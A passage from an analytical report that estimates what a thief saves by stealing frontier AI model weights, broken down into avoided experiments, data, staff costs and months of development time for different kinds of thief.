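A group with no AI laboratory has done none of the work, so step 4 removes nothing. It can read the same papers as everyone else but has nobody experienced enough to apply them. If public knowledge lets it skip 20% to 40% of the experiments and inexperience makes the rest 1.3 to 1.5 times as expensive, the repeat share is about 0.8 to 1.2. These inputs are judgements, since no one has measured how such a group would fare. The exact value seldom matters much, because most such groups would not have built a model and the cap limits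 their saving, but it could matter a great deal for a rich government with no AI industry. The lower end of the range would be more realistic if that government could hire people from leading laboratories.

For a capable follower, the MiniMax and Z.ai figures suggest 0.36 to 0.76 in step 3. A follower a few months behind the leaders may have already done a quarter to a half of this work, leaving half to three quarters still to do. Half of 0.36 is 0.18 and three quarters of 0.76 is 0.57, so a range of 0.2 to 0.6 seems reasonable, with 0.4 as a central value. The upper end suits a recent model built with unpublished methods, and the lower end suits an older model or a thief that has hired the developer's former staff.

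A rival at the frontier has already developed a model of similar quality on its own, so step 4 removes nearly everything. Only the experiments behind abilities in which the stolen model is clearly better remain. If those make up at most a fifth of the total, the repeat share is between 0 and 0.2. It would be zero if the rival's model were as good at everything the rival cares about.

The last column below applies these values to all $4.5 billion of OpenAI's experiments in 2024. Step 2 would reduce the amounts for any single model.

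| Thief | Repeat share | Central value | Share of OpenAI's 2024 experiments avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no AI laboratory | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.0 | $3.6 billion to $5.4 billion |
| Capable follower | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion |
| Rival at the frontier | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | $0 to $0.9 billion |

Changing the repeat share by 0.1 changes the result by about $450 million, more than the central estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's entire final run. Finding out what the thief already knew is therefore a better use of an estimator's limited time than refining the price of a chip-hour.

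The repeat share is a fraction of what the victim spent, so it must be used with the victim's own multiplier or total. For a model stolen from OpenAI, the multiplier is about 10. Using MiniMax's multiplier of 4 because the thief is also a follower, and then applying a follower's repeat share of 0.4, would count the benefit of learning from others twice. With a final run of $480 million, this mistake would give about $0.7 billion in avoided experiments, instead of the $1.8 billion given by the follower's central value.

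## Adding data, from licences to expert labour

Estimates of the cost of training data for a single model range from a few million dollars to tens of billions, because people define that cost differently. Developers take most of their text from the web for almost nothing. They spend substantial sums on a much smaller amount of material that experts and specialist companies make to order, and a thief who would otherwise have built a model mainly saves that expense.

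### Web text and licences

Kandpal and Raffel (2025) point out in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers have collected most training text for almost nothing by scraping the web. Storing it is also cheap. At four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would fill about 60 terabytes. If storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $18,000 a year, and keeping a raw crawl a hundred times larger would cost about $1.8 million a year.

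Filtering adds little to the cost. A developer might run a one-billion-parameter model over 150 trillion tokens to decide which tenth to keep. At two FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 3e23 FLOP, or about 240,000 chip-hours at 35% utilisation, and costs roughly $0.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. Removing duplicates is usually cheaper, because software can compare short fingerprints of the documents without running a model. A few million dollars therefore seems a reasonable estimate for crawling, storage and filtering, excluding engineers' pay, though video would raise it.

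Publishers and platforms charge for material that is harder to scrape or legally riskier to use. Kandpal and Raffel list deals with The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley, Vox Media, Reddit and Shutterstock, but give no prices. As Reddit prepared to list its shares in early 2024, it told investors that its data licences were worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. That is about $70 million to $100 million a year from all its licensees, so one developer probably pays less than that for even a large platform's data. Some deals also cover more than training. The Atlantic announced its agreement with OpenAI as a product and content partnership, and any fee for showing articles to ChatGPT's users doesn't belong in the cost of the weights.

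Many thieves would not have bought these licences. More and more website owners ask others not to crawl their sites, but Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignore such requests, and a thief probably would too. A licence fee counts towards the saving if the thief would have paid it, for instance to get data from an archive that crawlers can't access.

### The price of paying every author

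Kandpal and Raffel's own estimate is thousands of times higher than the cost of scraping, because they want to know what developers would owe the people who wrote the text. They calculate what it would cost to hire people to write as many words of coherent text as a model's training data contains. They assume the writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At 1,800 words an hour, a thousand words cost $2.14.

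Both assumptions are deliberately low. Writing 30 words a minute leaves no time to think, and the researchers note that at that speed their own paper would have taken about two hours to write. Their method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although the 15th edition required an investment of $32 million before printing. The method also ignores quality, so it assigns the same cost to a textbook and a forum thread of equal length.

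They applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the data cost at least ten times as much as the training, and the usual range was 10 to 1,000 times. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Pricing each of DeepSeek-V3's tokens as a word gives about $32 billion, which is close to 6,000 times the $5.6 million run. (Most tokens are shorter than a word, so a strict count would be somewhat lower.) DeepSeek's ratio is so high mainly because its run was cheap. If GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, its data would cost about $12 billion. DeepSeek's data would then cost less than three times as much as GPT-4's, even though its ratio is twenty times as high.

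Kandpal and Raffel's replacement cost is what it would cost to write an equally useful dataset from scratch. No thief would have paid that, because nobody hires millions of writers to produce text that is already on the web. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay such sums, not that they already do, and calculate that for three of ten companies the cost would exceed a year's revenue. They also present the opposing view that a model learns from text much as a reader does, and a reader doesn't owe an author the cost of writing a blog post.

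If a court or legislature did require payment, honest developers would face much higher costs, but probably still lower than Kandpal and Raffel estimate. Collections of public-domain and openly licensed text already hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words, and Kandpal and Raffel also cite research in which training on the same text four times lost little quality. A thief willing to ignore the law could go on scraping, so even then the estimate would be the wrong figure for what the thief saves.

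### Experts who write and grade answers

Post-training needs material that the web doesn't supply, such as a lawyer's example answer or a doctor's grading of two diagnoses. Companies such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor recruit these experts and sell their work to AI developers. No developer has published what it pays these companies, so their revenues are the best available evidence of this spending.

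Ben's Bites' *A look at Scale AI rival Surge AI* relays a report that Surge AI told its staff it had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, compared with $870 million at Scale AI. Scale AI (2026) describes 2025 as its biggest year of revenue and mentions over $1 billion in new business. The new-business figure is hard to use in an estimate because it may not be revenue yet and includes Scale's applications as well as its data.

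Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025, according to documents seen by The Information. About 91% of that, or $560 million, came from makers of foundation models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its largest customers, but the published part of the documents doesn't show how much each one paid.

Reports about these companies often give annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing this fast, that figure is far above what customers paid over the year. Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $450 million by September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but The Information's growth figure implies revenue of only about $360 million for the whole of 2025. By June 2026 the annualised figure had reached $2 billion, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*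 (茄子, 2026).

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In February 2026 it had more than 30,000 of them and paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to a Ukrainian report, Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Some earned up to $100 an hour, 26 times the wage in Kandpal and Raffel's calculation. The gross price a developer pays Mercor already includes the contractors' pay, so an estimator should count only the gross price.

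A capable follower can buy much the same labour. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants more Chinese model developers as clients. Куликова recounts in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the head of Micro1, a competitor, publicly attacked Mercor for selling training data to China. Mercor's chief executive denied that this helps anyone copy American models and said Chinese clients account for less than 1% of revenue. At the pace of early 2026, that would be under about $6 million in six months, so Chinese developers either buy elsewhere, make their own data or do without much of it.

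### Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

Besides tasks and graders, reinforcement learning (RL) requires an environment for the model to work in, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building start-ups about what environments and tasks cost. Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task can in rare cases reach $20,000.

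A realistic environment, if the task needs one, costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to a SemiAnalysis figure that Barber and Denain quote, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the expensive copy adds $1,000 per task and the simple one adds $67. Each coding task usually has its own environment, but these are relatively cheap to set up.

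Contracts for RL environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The best-known number for a whole laboratory comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. No published account confirms that Anthropic spent the money.

The sum can be checked for plausibility. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what a developer spends on computing for one task. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, a run costs $480 per task. Five such runs over the task's life cost $2,400. Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion it draws, that developers should buy more expensive tasks. The $15 also looks more like a price for customers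 than a developer's own cost.

By Mechanize's estimate, 500,000 tasks would take $1.2 billion of computing and 5 million would take $12 billion. Anthropic's R&D compute for a whole year comes to roughly $12 billion, based on Tom's Hardware's calculation of at least $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026. So if Anthropic spent $1 billion on environments, it probably bought fewer, more expensive tasks, or used much less computing on each. Either way, it spent far more on computing than on environments. Barber and Denain expect the same at OpenAI, for which they report projected R&D compute spending of $19 billion in 2026.

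Part of what a developer pays for a task may be for exclusivity, which keeps the task from competitors but is of no use to a thief who only wants an equally good model. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If the victim paid $2,000 for an exclusive task, the thief saved about $400 to $500, the price of a similar non-exclusive task.

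| Amount | Period | What it covers | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 2024 | Surge AI's revenue | Surge AI, in Ben's Bites |
| $870 million | 2024 | Scale AI's revenue | Press report, in Ben's Bites |
| Over $1 billion | 2025 | Scale AI's new business, data and applications | Scale AI |
| $614 million | First half of 2026 | Mercor's gross revenue | Company documents, in The Information |
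| Over $1 billion | A year from September 2025 | RL environments that Anthropic discussed buying | Press report, in Barber and Denain |

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anyone estimating the cost of a Claude model has to decide whether to include the settlement, which could easily be the largest data cost.

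The settlement resembles a cost of obtaining data because Anthropic wanted the books for training, took them without paying and paid later. Such payments may recur, since Anthropic's share prospectus lists copyright disputes over training among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a company that trains on books must expect to pay for them eventually, the price of text includes settlements as well as licence fees.

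The argument for calling the settlement a penalty is that Anthropic could have used the same books lawfully for far less. The judge had already held that training on the books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. At an assumed $30 each, 500,000 printed books would have cost $15 million, about 1% of the settlement, plus scanning. Anthropic paid the rest because it had pirated the books. The settlement also gave it no licence for future training.

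A thief of the weights would probably have paid neither amount. Someone willing to steal a model would probably also use pirated books, and the pirate libraries were open to others besides Anthropic. Book authors would have little chance of collecting damages from a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. A follower with customers and assets in the United States would have had reason to fear a similar lawsuit, but it could have avoided one by buying copies, so its saving is much closer to $15 million than to $1.5 billion.

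Most of the settlement is best treated as a penalty. It counts toward Anthropic's historical cost if the books helped train the model in question. The thief's saving should be counted as zero, or as the price of the books for a follower that would have obeyed the law.

### What the weights leave out

A thief who steals model weights gets the abilities that the training data produced, but not the data. For example, a model trained on 100,000 accounting tasks is better at accounting, but it can reproduce at most fragments of those tasks. The thief has to collect or buy data to train a successor, and may need some sooner to remove a watermark.

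A follower that goes on building its own models saves less, because it still has to buy data for the next one. Suppose it had planned to spend $100 million on expert answers and tasks, and would still need $60 million worth of them for its next model. The theft saves it only $40 million, plus whatever it gains from paying the $60 million later. A group that only wants to use the stolen model saves the whole $100 million, provided it would otherwise have built its own.

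The stolen model can replace some of the missing data. The thief can have it write solutions and train a new model on the good ones, and the developer can't stop this by closing an account. The old tasks also lose value as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeds on about 70% of its attempts. The developer will also need harder tasks for its next model, so the data the thief lacks is worth less than the developer originally paid for it.

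### Entering data once

Data spending overlaps with other parts of the estimate, so some costs can be counted twice. The most common overlap is synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes. If a developer generates and filters it on its own chips, the cost is already in R&D compute. Environments can also lead to double counting, because developers use them to produce successful solutions as training examples. The purchase price of the environment belongs under data, but the computing that produced the solutions does not. Mechanize's $2,400 per task is also a computing cost, already part of the final run or the experiments.

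Developers also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been doing substantially more of this. The pay of the teams that build them belongs under staff. An estimator who adds a laboratory's budget for environments to its payments to data companies should check for overlap, because Mercor and Surge AI sell environments as well as expert labour. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments, as 茄子 reports.

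No source gives OpenAI's data spending for 2024, so it has to be estimated from the market as a whole. Surge AI and Scale AI together took in about $1.9 billion that year from all customers. If 10% to 20% of that came from OpenAI, it paid them $190 million to $370 million. Licences might add tens of millions of dollars, perhaps more than $100 million, and crawling might add a few million. RL tasks probably added little, because early reasoning models trained mostly on mathematics and code, where tasks were relatively easy to produce. A range of $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion seems reasonable, with $0.3 billion as a central value. This is below the roughly $2.8 billion that OpenAI's leaked accounts leave for all R&D expenses other than computing, including staff.

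Most of this data would have been useful for any of OpenAI's main language models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so one set of pre-training data served them all. A thief who took only one of these models would still save the full cost of the data behind it, as with shared experiments.

A group with no AI laboratory has a repeat share for data of about 1, so it would save the full $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion, subject to the cap. For a capable follower, 0.2 to 0.6 seems about right, since it already owns some data, can buy tasks without exclusivity and will need more data for its next model anyway. It would save $40 million to $300 million, with a central value of $120 million. A rival at the frontier, with a repeat share of at most 0.2, would save no more than $100 million. These shares are judgements, but errors in them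 affect the estimate less than errors in the share for experiments. Changing the follower's share for data by 0.1 changes its estimated saving by about $30 million, compared with $450 million for the same change in its share for experiments.

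## Adding staff and know-how

Besides computing and data, a developer pays for the researchers and engineers who plan the experiments, write the training code and keep the final run going. Published estimates of staff's share of costs range from 15% to 49%, mostly because the sources divide staff costs by different totals.

### Two ways to measure the staff share

Cottier and colleagues estimated how much of the cost of developing a single model goes to staff. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), researchers, engineers and managers accounted for 29–49% of each model's cost, or roughly a fifth to a third if equity pay is excluded. The rest was hardware and electricity. The total leaves out bought data and the cost of serving customers.

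GPT-4's staff cost can only be estimated roughly. OpenAI listed 284 contributors, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that a contributor typically spent 20% of full-time hours on the model, though they considered anything from 5% to 80% plausible. That makes about 57 full-time people. At their median cost of $330,000 per person, the team cost about $19 million a year. If the work took two years, which is our assumption, staff cost $37 million, or 29% of the total once we add the $90 million of hardware. If contributors spent 40% of their time instead, the staff cost doubles. Cottier and colleagues warn against applying their staff shares to later models, and they consider Gemini Ultra's 49% unusually high even for its time.

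Epoch AI instead broke down three companies' total spending in 2025. The table shows its figures in millions of dollars and percentages calculated from them.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
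| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute as share of total | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Staff as share of total | at most 30% | 15% | 23% |

Only MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed enough for Epoch AI to separate staff from other costs. Epoch AI took its Anthropic figures from press reports of the company's projections, and Anthropic's share prospectus has since replaced them. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That lowers its compute share to 58%, close to the shares at MiniMax and Z.ai.

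The remaining 42% includes large costs other than pay. Going by the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Anthropic spent about $8 billion on things other than computing in the first half of 2026, and at least $2.7 billion of that was fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. A charitable donation programme cost another $2.1 billion over the first nine months, CNN Chile reports. The company's R&D expenses are also a poor guide to pay, because they are mostly computing.

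The two measures are closer than they look. Staff made up 25% of the combined cost of staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Cottier and colleagues measured hardware cost by the value the hardware lost, which averaged about half the rental price. Doubling the compute cost in their totals would lower the staff share from 29–49% to about 17–32%, a range that includes both Chinese companies. The measures still differ in scope, since Epoch AI's staff figures probably include salespeople and administrators.

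### Pay in shares

Shares are a large part of pay at AI companies, and their recorded cost depends on the company's value on a particular day. In June 2025, Anthropic granted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that the holder receives after staying for a set time and meeting other conditions. The company counted them as $9.26 million of pay. At the end of the year they were worth about $30.3 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that price, the units were worth $143 million.

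The value on the day of the grant is the best of the three for estimating the saving, because it is closest to what someone else would have had to offer for the same work. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, each letting him buy a share for $1.30. His gain at the listing price would be over $1.1 billion, but Anthropic didn't have to promise him that much to hire him.

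Even the grant-day value is only approximate. Staff may value shares below their official price because they can't easily sell them. In a 2025 buyback described in The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, people who had worked at Anthropic for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. Staff may also value shares above the official price, since many people join a start-up because they expect its shares to rise. A government laboratory or a criminal group has no such shares to offer and might have needed to pay more in cash.

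Accounting rules can also put the cost in the wrong year. Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of share-based pay for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Neither amount includes restricted stock units, because those also depended on the company going public. If it had listed on 30 June, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once for work that staff had already done. The 2025 accounts therefore leave out part of that year's pay, while the accounts for the quarter of the listing would include pay for earlier work. Spreading each grant over the years in which the employee earns it works better.

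Today's share price matters if the thief would have had to hire people away from Anthropic. Most of its staff would want compensation for the shares they gave up by leaving. At the end of June, Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock units it had granted. Divided among the 5,300 people who worked there three months later, that is about $4.5 million each, valued at the time of the grants. The shares have risen a great deal since, so poaching even fifty employees in late 2026 could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

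### A model and the ability to build one

While staff work on a model, they learn how to build the next one. They find out which ideas fail, how to tell a harmless fluctuation in training from the start of a failure, and whom to ask when something breaks. The weights contain none of this know-how. Anthropic's prospectus lists the loss of key staff among the risks to its business. If those people left, the company would still have its weights, code and records, so it must expect to lose something that isn't in any file. A thief who has only the weights would lack the code and records too. Hytera got further with Motorola's secrets because it had also hired some of the engineers.

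A stolen model might do some of the missing engineers' work. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). But Anthropic gave investors both figures about its own product, and volume of code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic evidently still needed people, since it increased its headcount by about 170% in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

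With better tools, a team starting in late 2026 might need fewer months of programming than OpenAI needed in 2024. An honest team could rent Claude or a similar model to help with the programming, so the tools lower the staff cost that a thief avoids. An estimator pricing a recent theft should therefore reduce staff-month figures from older projects.

### Whether to count the whole team

If a group with no AI researchers steals a model that took 200 people two years to build, it is unclear whether the group saved two years of pay for 200 people or the whole cost of creating a laboratory.

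The argument for counting only the work behind the model is that the thief still has no laboratory after the theft. If it had built one, it would have both a model and a team able to make another. Counting the full cost of the team as savings would be like counting the purchase price of a training cluster that the thief never received.

No one can hire 200 experienced people for exactly the hours that one model requires. A newcomer has to pay recruiters and managers, offer contracts long enough to attract good people, and keep paying staff while they learn to work together. It may also have to train a bad model or two first. If it wanted only one model, most of this spending would count toward that model's cost.

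Both arguments fit the formula if we subtract the team's later value. Suppose a government would have spent $900 million to hire a team and pay it until the first model was finished (the figures are invented). If it wanted only one model and would then have closed the laboratory, the theft saves it the whole $900 million. If it planned to continue and the team would have been worth $500 million for later models, the theft saves it $400 million, and the government still has to hire the team later. For a gang that would never have opened a laboratory, the cap applies instead.

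A capable follower already has a team, so theft doesn't save it the cost of creating one. It pays its researchers whether or not it steals, but stealing frees their time for other work. As with chips that a thief already owns, the market price is a reasonable measure of that time's value if the follower is short of researchers, as most AI companies are.

### Estimating the staff cost

The direct way to estimate the cost is to count people:

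> Staff cost = full-time people working on models × months × full monthly cost per person

The full cost of staff includes salary, taxes, benefits and shares at their value on the day of the grant. Cottier and colleagues add 25–40% to base salaries for taxes and benefits. The estimate should use the average headcount over the development period, because AI companies grow so fast that the headcount at release is far too high. OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 employees within 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

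For OpenAI in 2024, the calculation needs several assumptions:

- **Employees:** 1,200 on average, which is roughly what we get if the company doubled again from 770 during the year.
- **Share working on models:** 60%, or about 700 people. This is a guess.
- **Period:** 12 months.
- **Full cost:** $80,000 a month, or just under $1 million a year. Anthropic's share-based pay for 2025 comes to about $750,000 per employee if it had 1,600 on average, and Cottier and colleagues' figures for salary, taxes and benefits add about $200,000.

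The result is about $0.7 billion.

The staff shares provide a check. MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of R&D compute, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Those ratios would put OpenAI's staff spending at $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion, based on its $5 billion of R&D compute. Cottier and colleagues' range gives $2.0 billion to $4.8 billion, but the upper part of that exceeds the $2.8 billion that the leaked accounts leave for all R&D expenses other than compute, including staff and data.

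The share method probably overestimates staff costs, because a company can increase its computing much faster than its staff. Its estimate of $1.7 billion would mean that each of the 700 people cost $2.4 million a year. The headcount estimate could easily be too low, since OpenAI may have had more people working on models or paid them more than assumed. A range of $0.5 billion to $2 billion seems reasonable, with $1 billion as a central value. One good source on OpenAI's headcount and pay in 2024 would narrow this range more than refining the shares would.

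This amount covers all of OpenAI's models. The 57 people who worked full-time on GPT-4 were about 15% of the company's staff in early 2023. If GPT-4.5 used the same share of 1,200 employees for 18 months, its own team cost about $260 million. The work behind the model would have cost at least that much, because this estimate leaves out the people whose earlier research GPT-4.5 relied on.

Researchers spend much of their time on experiments, so the repeat shares for experiments are a sensible starting point for staff too. With the central value of $1 billion for OpenAI's staff, they give:

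| Thief | Repeat share | Staff cost avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no AI laboratory | 0.8 to 1.2 | $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion, plus the net cost of creating a team |
| Capable follower | 0.2 to 0.6 | $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion |
| Rival at the frontier | 0 to 0.2 | $0 to $0.2 billion |

These amounts exclude salespeople, the engineers who run ChatGPT for customers, and the outside experts already counted under data. The pay of the thief's own engineers still has to be subtracted.

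## Valuing the time saved

Stealing a model's weights saves time as well as money. Even the richest companies need months to develop a frontier model, because much of the work happens in sequence. A thief who could have paid for all the computing, data and staff counted so far would still have had to wait months, while a thief who steals the weights only has to get them running.

### Why money can't replace the months

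A developer first has to get the chips, and large orders take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough waits for different amounts of spending:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
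| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |

A determined company can build a cluster faster. xAI built its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI treats this as an exception.

In 2026, even renting chips became slow. By spring, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September, SemiAnalysis reports. In November, new orders for Nvidia's B300 chips faced a wait of 26 to 40 weeks, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) traces these figures to Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, which relied on unnamed suppliers. Nvidia has indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year, according to *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI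 Mania* (Martin, 2026).

Anthropic's case shows that money alone does little to save time. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips for the company, but the lenders expect to release the money in about 16 stages over more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November 2026. An estimator should therefore use the waiting times for chips on the date of the theft.

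Experiments add more time once the chips are running. A laboratory can run twenty tests at once, but it needs their results to choose the next twenty. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that even a follower that knew a leader's methods on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. In practice, the follower would also have to find out what works. A small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1.

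The final training run takes about two months or more. DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours imply a run of 57 days, and Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at about nine months, probably around 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

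A simple calculation gives the same limit. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date and lasts L years, and each dollar buys more training the later the run starts, at a continuous growth rate of g per year. The amount of useful training is then proportional to:

> L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the continuous yearly growth rate of training efficiency per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much speed per dollar. Together they give a factor of 4.05 a year, so g = ln 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier estimate of 14 to 15 months for the limit.

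A developer can shorten a run by using more chips, but it has to get them first. Extra chips also help less with the token-by-token generation in reinforcement learning.

### How many months each thief saves

For a capable follower, the best evidence of the time saved is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day, Epoch found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the gap.

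The lag between the leaders' models and the best open-weight models approximates the time a follower would save by stealing a model. The companies behind those open-weight models, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are capable followers, and they need about four months to match a model that the leaders have released. If one of them had stolen the model on release day, it would have had that capability about four months sooner. An average follower would save more, because the comparison uses whichever open-weight model is best on each day.

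Four months probably understates the lag, even for the best followers. Epoch AI's test was lenient. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled scores. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central score raises the lag to six months. The capability gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances 14 points a year, which implies a lag of almost seven months.

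Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, though it calls its data imperfect. The index also leaves out models that leading companies have not released. A thief who steals one of these also saves the months before its release.

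Other measures mostly fall between three and seven months:

- On a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that the same model trailed by four to seven months in hacking tests, and that earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten.
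- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning.

A range of four to eight months seems reasonable for a capable follower. It would also fit many Chinese laboratories, with or without state backing. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, though the gap has varied from four to fourteen months.

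Four months is far too low for a group that has no laboratory and would otherwise have built the model itself. The group would need perhaps 6 to 24 months to get chips and hire a team at the same time, 6 to 9 months for experiments, and 3 to 6 months for the final training run, for a total of 15 to 39 months. The experiment time is a guess, and the upper end of the total is unlikely because improving methods would let the group use a smaller cluster. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an equally good model would need only a ninth as much computation after two years. An estimate that assumes such a long wait should also use the lower cost of the later run. If the group could have used an open-weight model instead, the theft saves it only the wait for one that is good enough.

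A rival at the frontier saves very little time by stealing a model's weights. Epoch AI counted 17 models that led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and half of them held the lead for about seven weeks or less. The rival would probably have matched the stolen model within three months, and may already have been training one as good.

| Thief | Months saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no AI laboratory | 15 to 39 | Time to get chips, experiment and train |
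| Capable follower | 4 to 8 | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
| Rival at the frontier | 0 to 3 | How long leading models stay ahead |

These figures assume that the theft happens on release day and that the thief can use the model at once.

### Three ways to price a month

One way to value the time saved is to divide the developer's annual R&D spending by twelve and multiply by the number of months saved. OpenAI's $19.18 billion for 2025 gives about $1.6 billion a month, or $6.4 billion for four months. The method needs only one figure from the accounts, and it shows what a leading company was willing to pay for a month of progress. For the running example, OpenAI in 2024, R&D spending of $7.81 billion gives $0.65 billion a month, or $2.6 billion for four months.

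But this measures what the developer's work cost, and the extra months may be worth much more or much less to the thief. The developer also spent some of the money on other models. A follower might have caught up while spending much less per month. MiniMax spent about $21 million a month on R&D compute and staff in the first nine months of 2025, so four months of its work cost about $84 million, while OpenAI's four months cost 76 times as much.

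A second way is to estimate the extra profit a seller would earn by having the model earlier. This is the right measure for a company that wants customers, because it would use the time to sell the model. Suppose a stolen model would add $80 million a month in sales and $30 million a month in serving costs (the figures are invented). Saving four months would then be worth $200 million.

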